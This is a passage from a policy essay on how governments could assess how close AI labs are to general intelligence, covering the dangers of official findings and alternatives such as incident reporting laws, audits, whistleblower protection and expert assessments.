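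Even if the memo is accurate and unbiased, it could do harm if it says that OpenAI is probably within two years of AGI. The president might speed up the labs to stay ahead of China, and China might speed up its own labs if it found out. The president might also take control of OpenAI, the kind of reaction that Kannegieter feared.

A finding about how close a lab is to general intelligence would be hard to keep secret, partly because anyone who learned of it early could make a lot of money from it. The share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's June order, according to Senator Gillibrand's office.

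State control needn't go badly. Belfield suggested in 2024 that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint project with companies, which he thought could be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to large firms or single countries. But he imagined the project starting as an agreed pilot and growing gradually, and a takeover in the weeks after an alarming memo would probably go much worse.

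A reassuring finding about a rival may not slow anyone down. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that it had very few, but the United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Similarly, the American bomb project continued after Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb.

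Judging that a lab is far from general intelligence also has dangers. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for a British research council and judged that the field had fallen well short of its promises. He was largely right at the time, but most British universities then lost support for AI research. A minister who reads a similar verdict today might cut the inspectors' budget, and would then be less likely to find out if the lab solved long-term memory soon afterwards.

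Some of this harm is avoidable. If inspectors reported every six months regardless of what they found, nobody could infer anything from a report's timing. The memo could also give a range and an expiry date, such as "a 10% to 30% chance within two years; do not rely on this after June".

A government that doesn't inspect AI labs still hears claims about how close they are to general intelligence. Altman tells it that much more capable models are coming soon, Marcus tells it that the industry exaggerates, and foreign governments hear both. An official finding would be more dangerous than these claims only because people would be more likely to believe it. That credibility is a good reason to take great care over the finding, but it is also why a government would want one.

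### What a government could learn without a visit

A government could avoid some of these dangers by requiring labs to report instead of sending inspectors. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as Gadinis notes, in addition to the summaries of risks from internal use described earlier. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A minister can learn from these reports that something has gone wrong inside a lab, sometimes with a model that the public has never seen. But the laws don't require labs to report how much capability their models still lack for general intelligence or how quickly they are closing the gap.

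A legislature could add those questions. A lab might have to report each quarter how long its agents usually work without help and how its best internal model scores on a fixed set of tasks. The minister would get comparable answers from every lab at almost no cost. He would still have to trust the labs to answer honestly and to include their best models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028, by which time a lab could have released many new models. OpenAI wants federal law to require yearly audits too. Khan points out that the audits OpenAI proposes would test whether a lab followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports were complete. She suggests that labs file unredacted versions of those reports with a regulator, which would also help anyone judging how close a lab is to general intelligence.

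California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. One provides for standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems. The two laws should make it easier to find competent people, but neither specifies what those people should assess about AGI.

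Gadinis wants a standards board independent of both government and industry, with auditors to check that labs comply. His model is international accounting, whose standards body was founded in 1973 but became independent of the profession only in 2001. An AI board that took 28 years to become independent would be too late for most of the forecasts discussed earlier. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum.

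Whistleblower protection is among the easier measures to pass, because legislators can copy existing laws on financial fraud. But an engineer who believes her lab is a year from AGI may not have seen a crime or safety failure, so a law that protects reports of "severe risks" might not cover her. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint uses that phrase without defining it.

Independent experts who report to the government would come closest to replacing an inspector. OpenAI's blueprint proposes regular assessments by certified outside organisations, whose findings would go to the American centre. The assessments would start with progress towards recursive self-improvement, highly capable internal models and security. A minister could learn a good deal from them about the speed of research.

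There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI). Under the blueprint, the labs would help develop the method and supply the measurements. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". She would let the labs contribute their expertise but leave the final wording to a public body, with published methods and independent validation.

| Alternative | What it could tell the minister | What it would leave open |
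|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Which serious incidents labs have reported | Capability and speed when nothing goes wrong |
| Compulsory questions about progress | The lab's own figures, in comparable form | Whether they are true and complete |
| Illinois's audits | Whether a lab's safety practices pass an outside check | How near the lab is to AGI |
| California's auditor laws | Which evaluators are qualified | What they would find |
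| Whistleblower protection | Facts that a lab has concealed | Anything employees don't know or won't risk reporting |
| Experts reporting to government | Speed, automation of research and some internal capabilities | What the labs don't show them, and when AGI will arrive |

The experts avoid the objections to inspection only if their access is limited. If they could choose which records to read and which staff to question, they could leak a secret as easily as an official could, and the government could misuse their findings just as easily. If the labs paid them, they would have even more reason than an official to stay on good terms with the labs.
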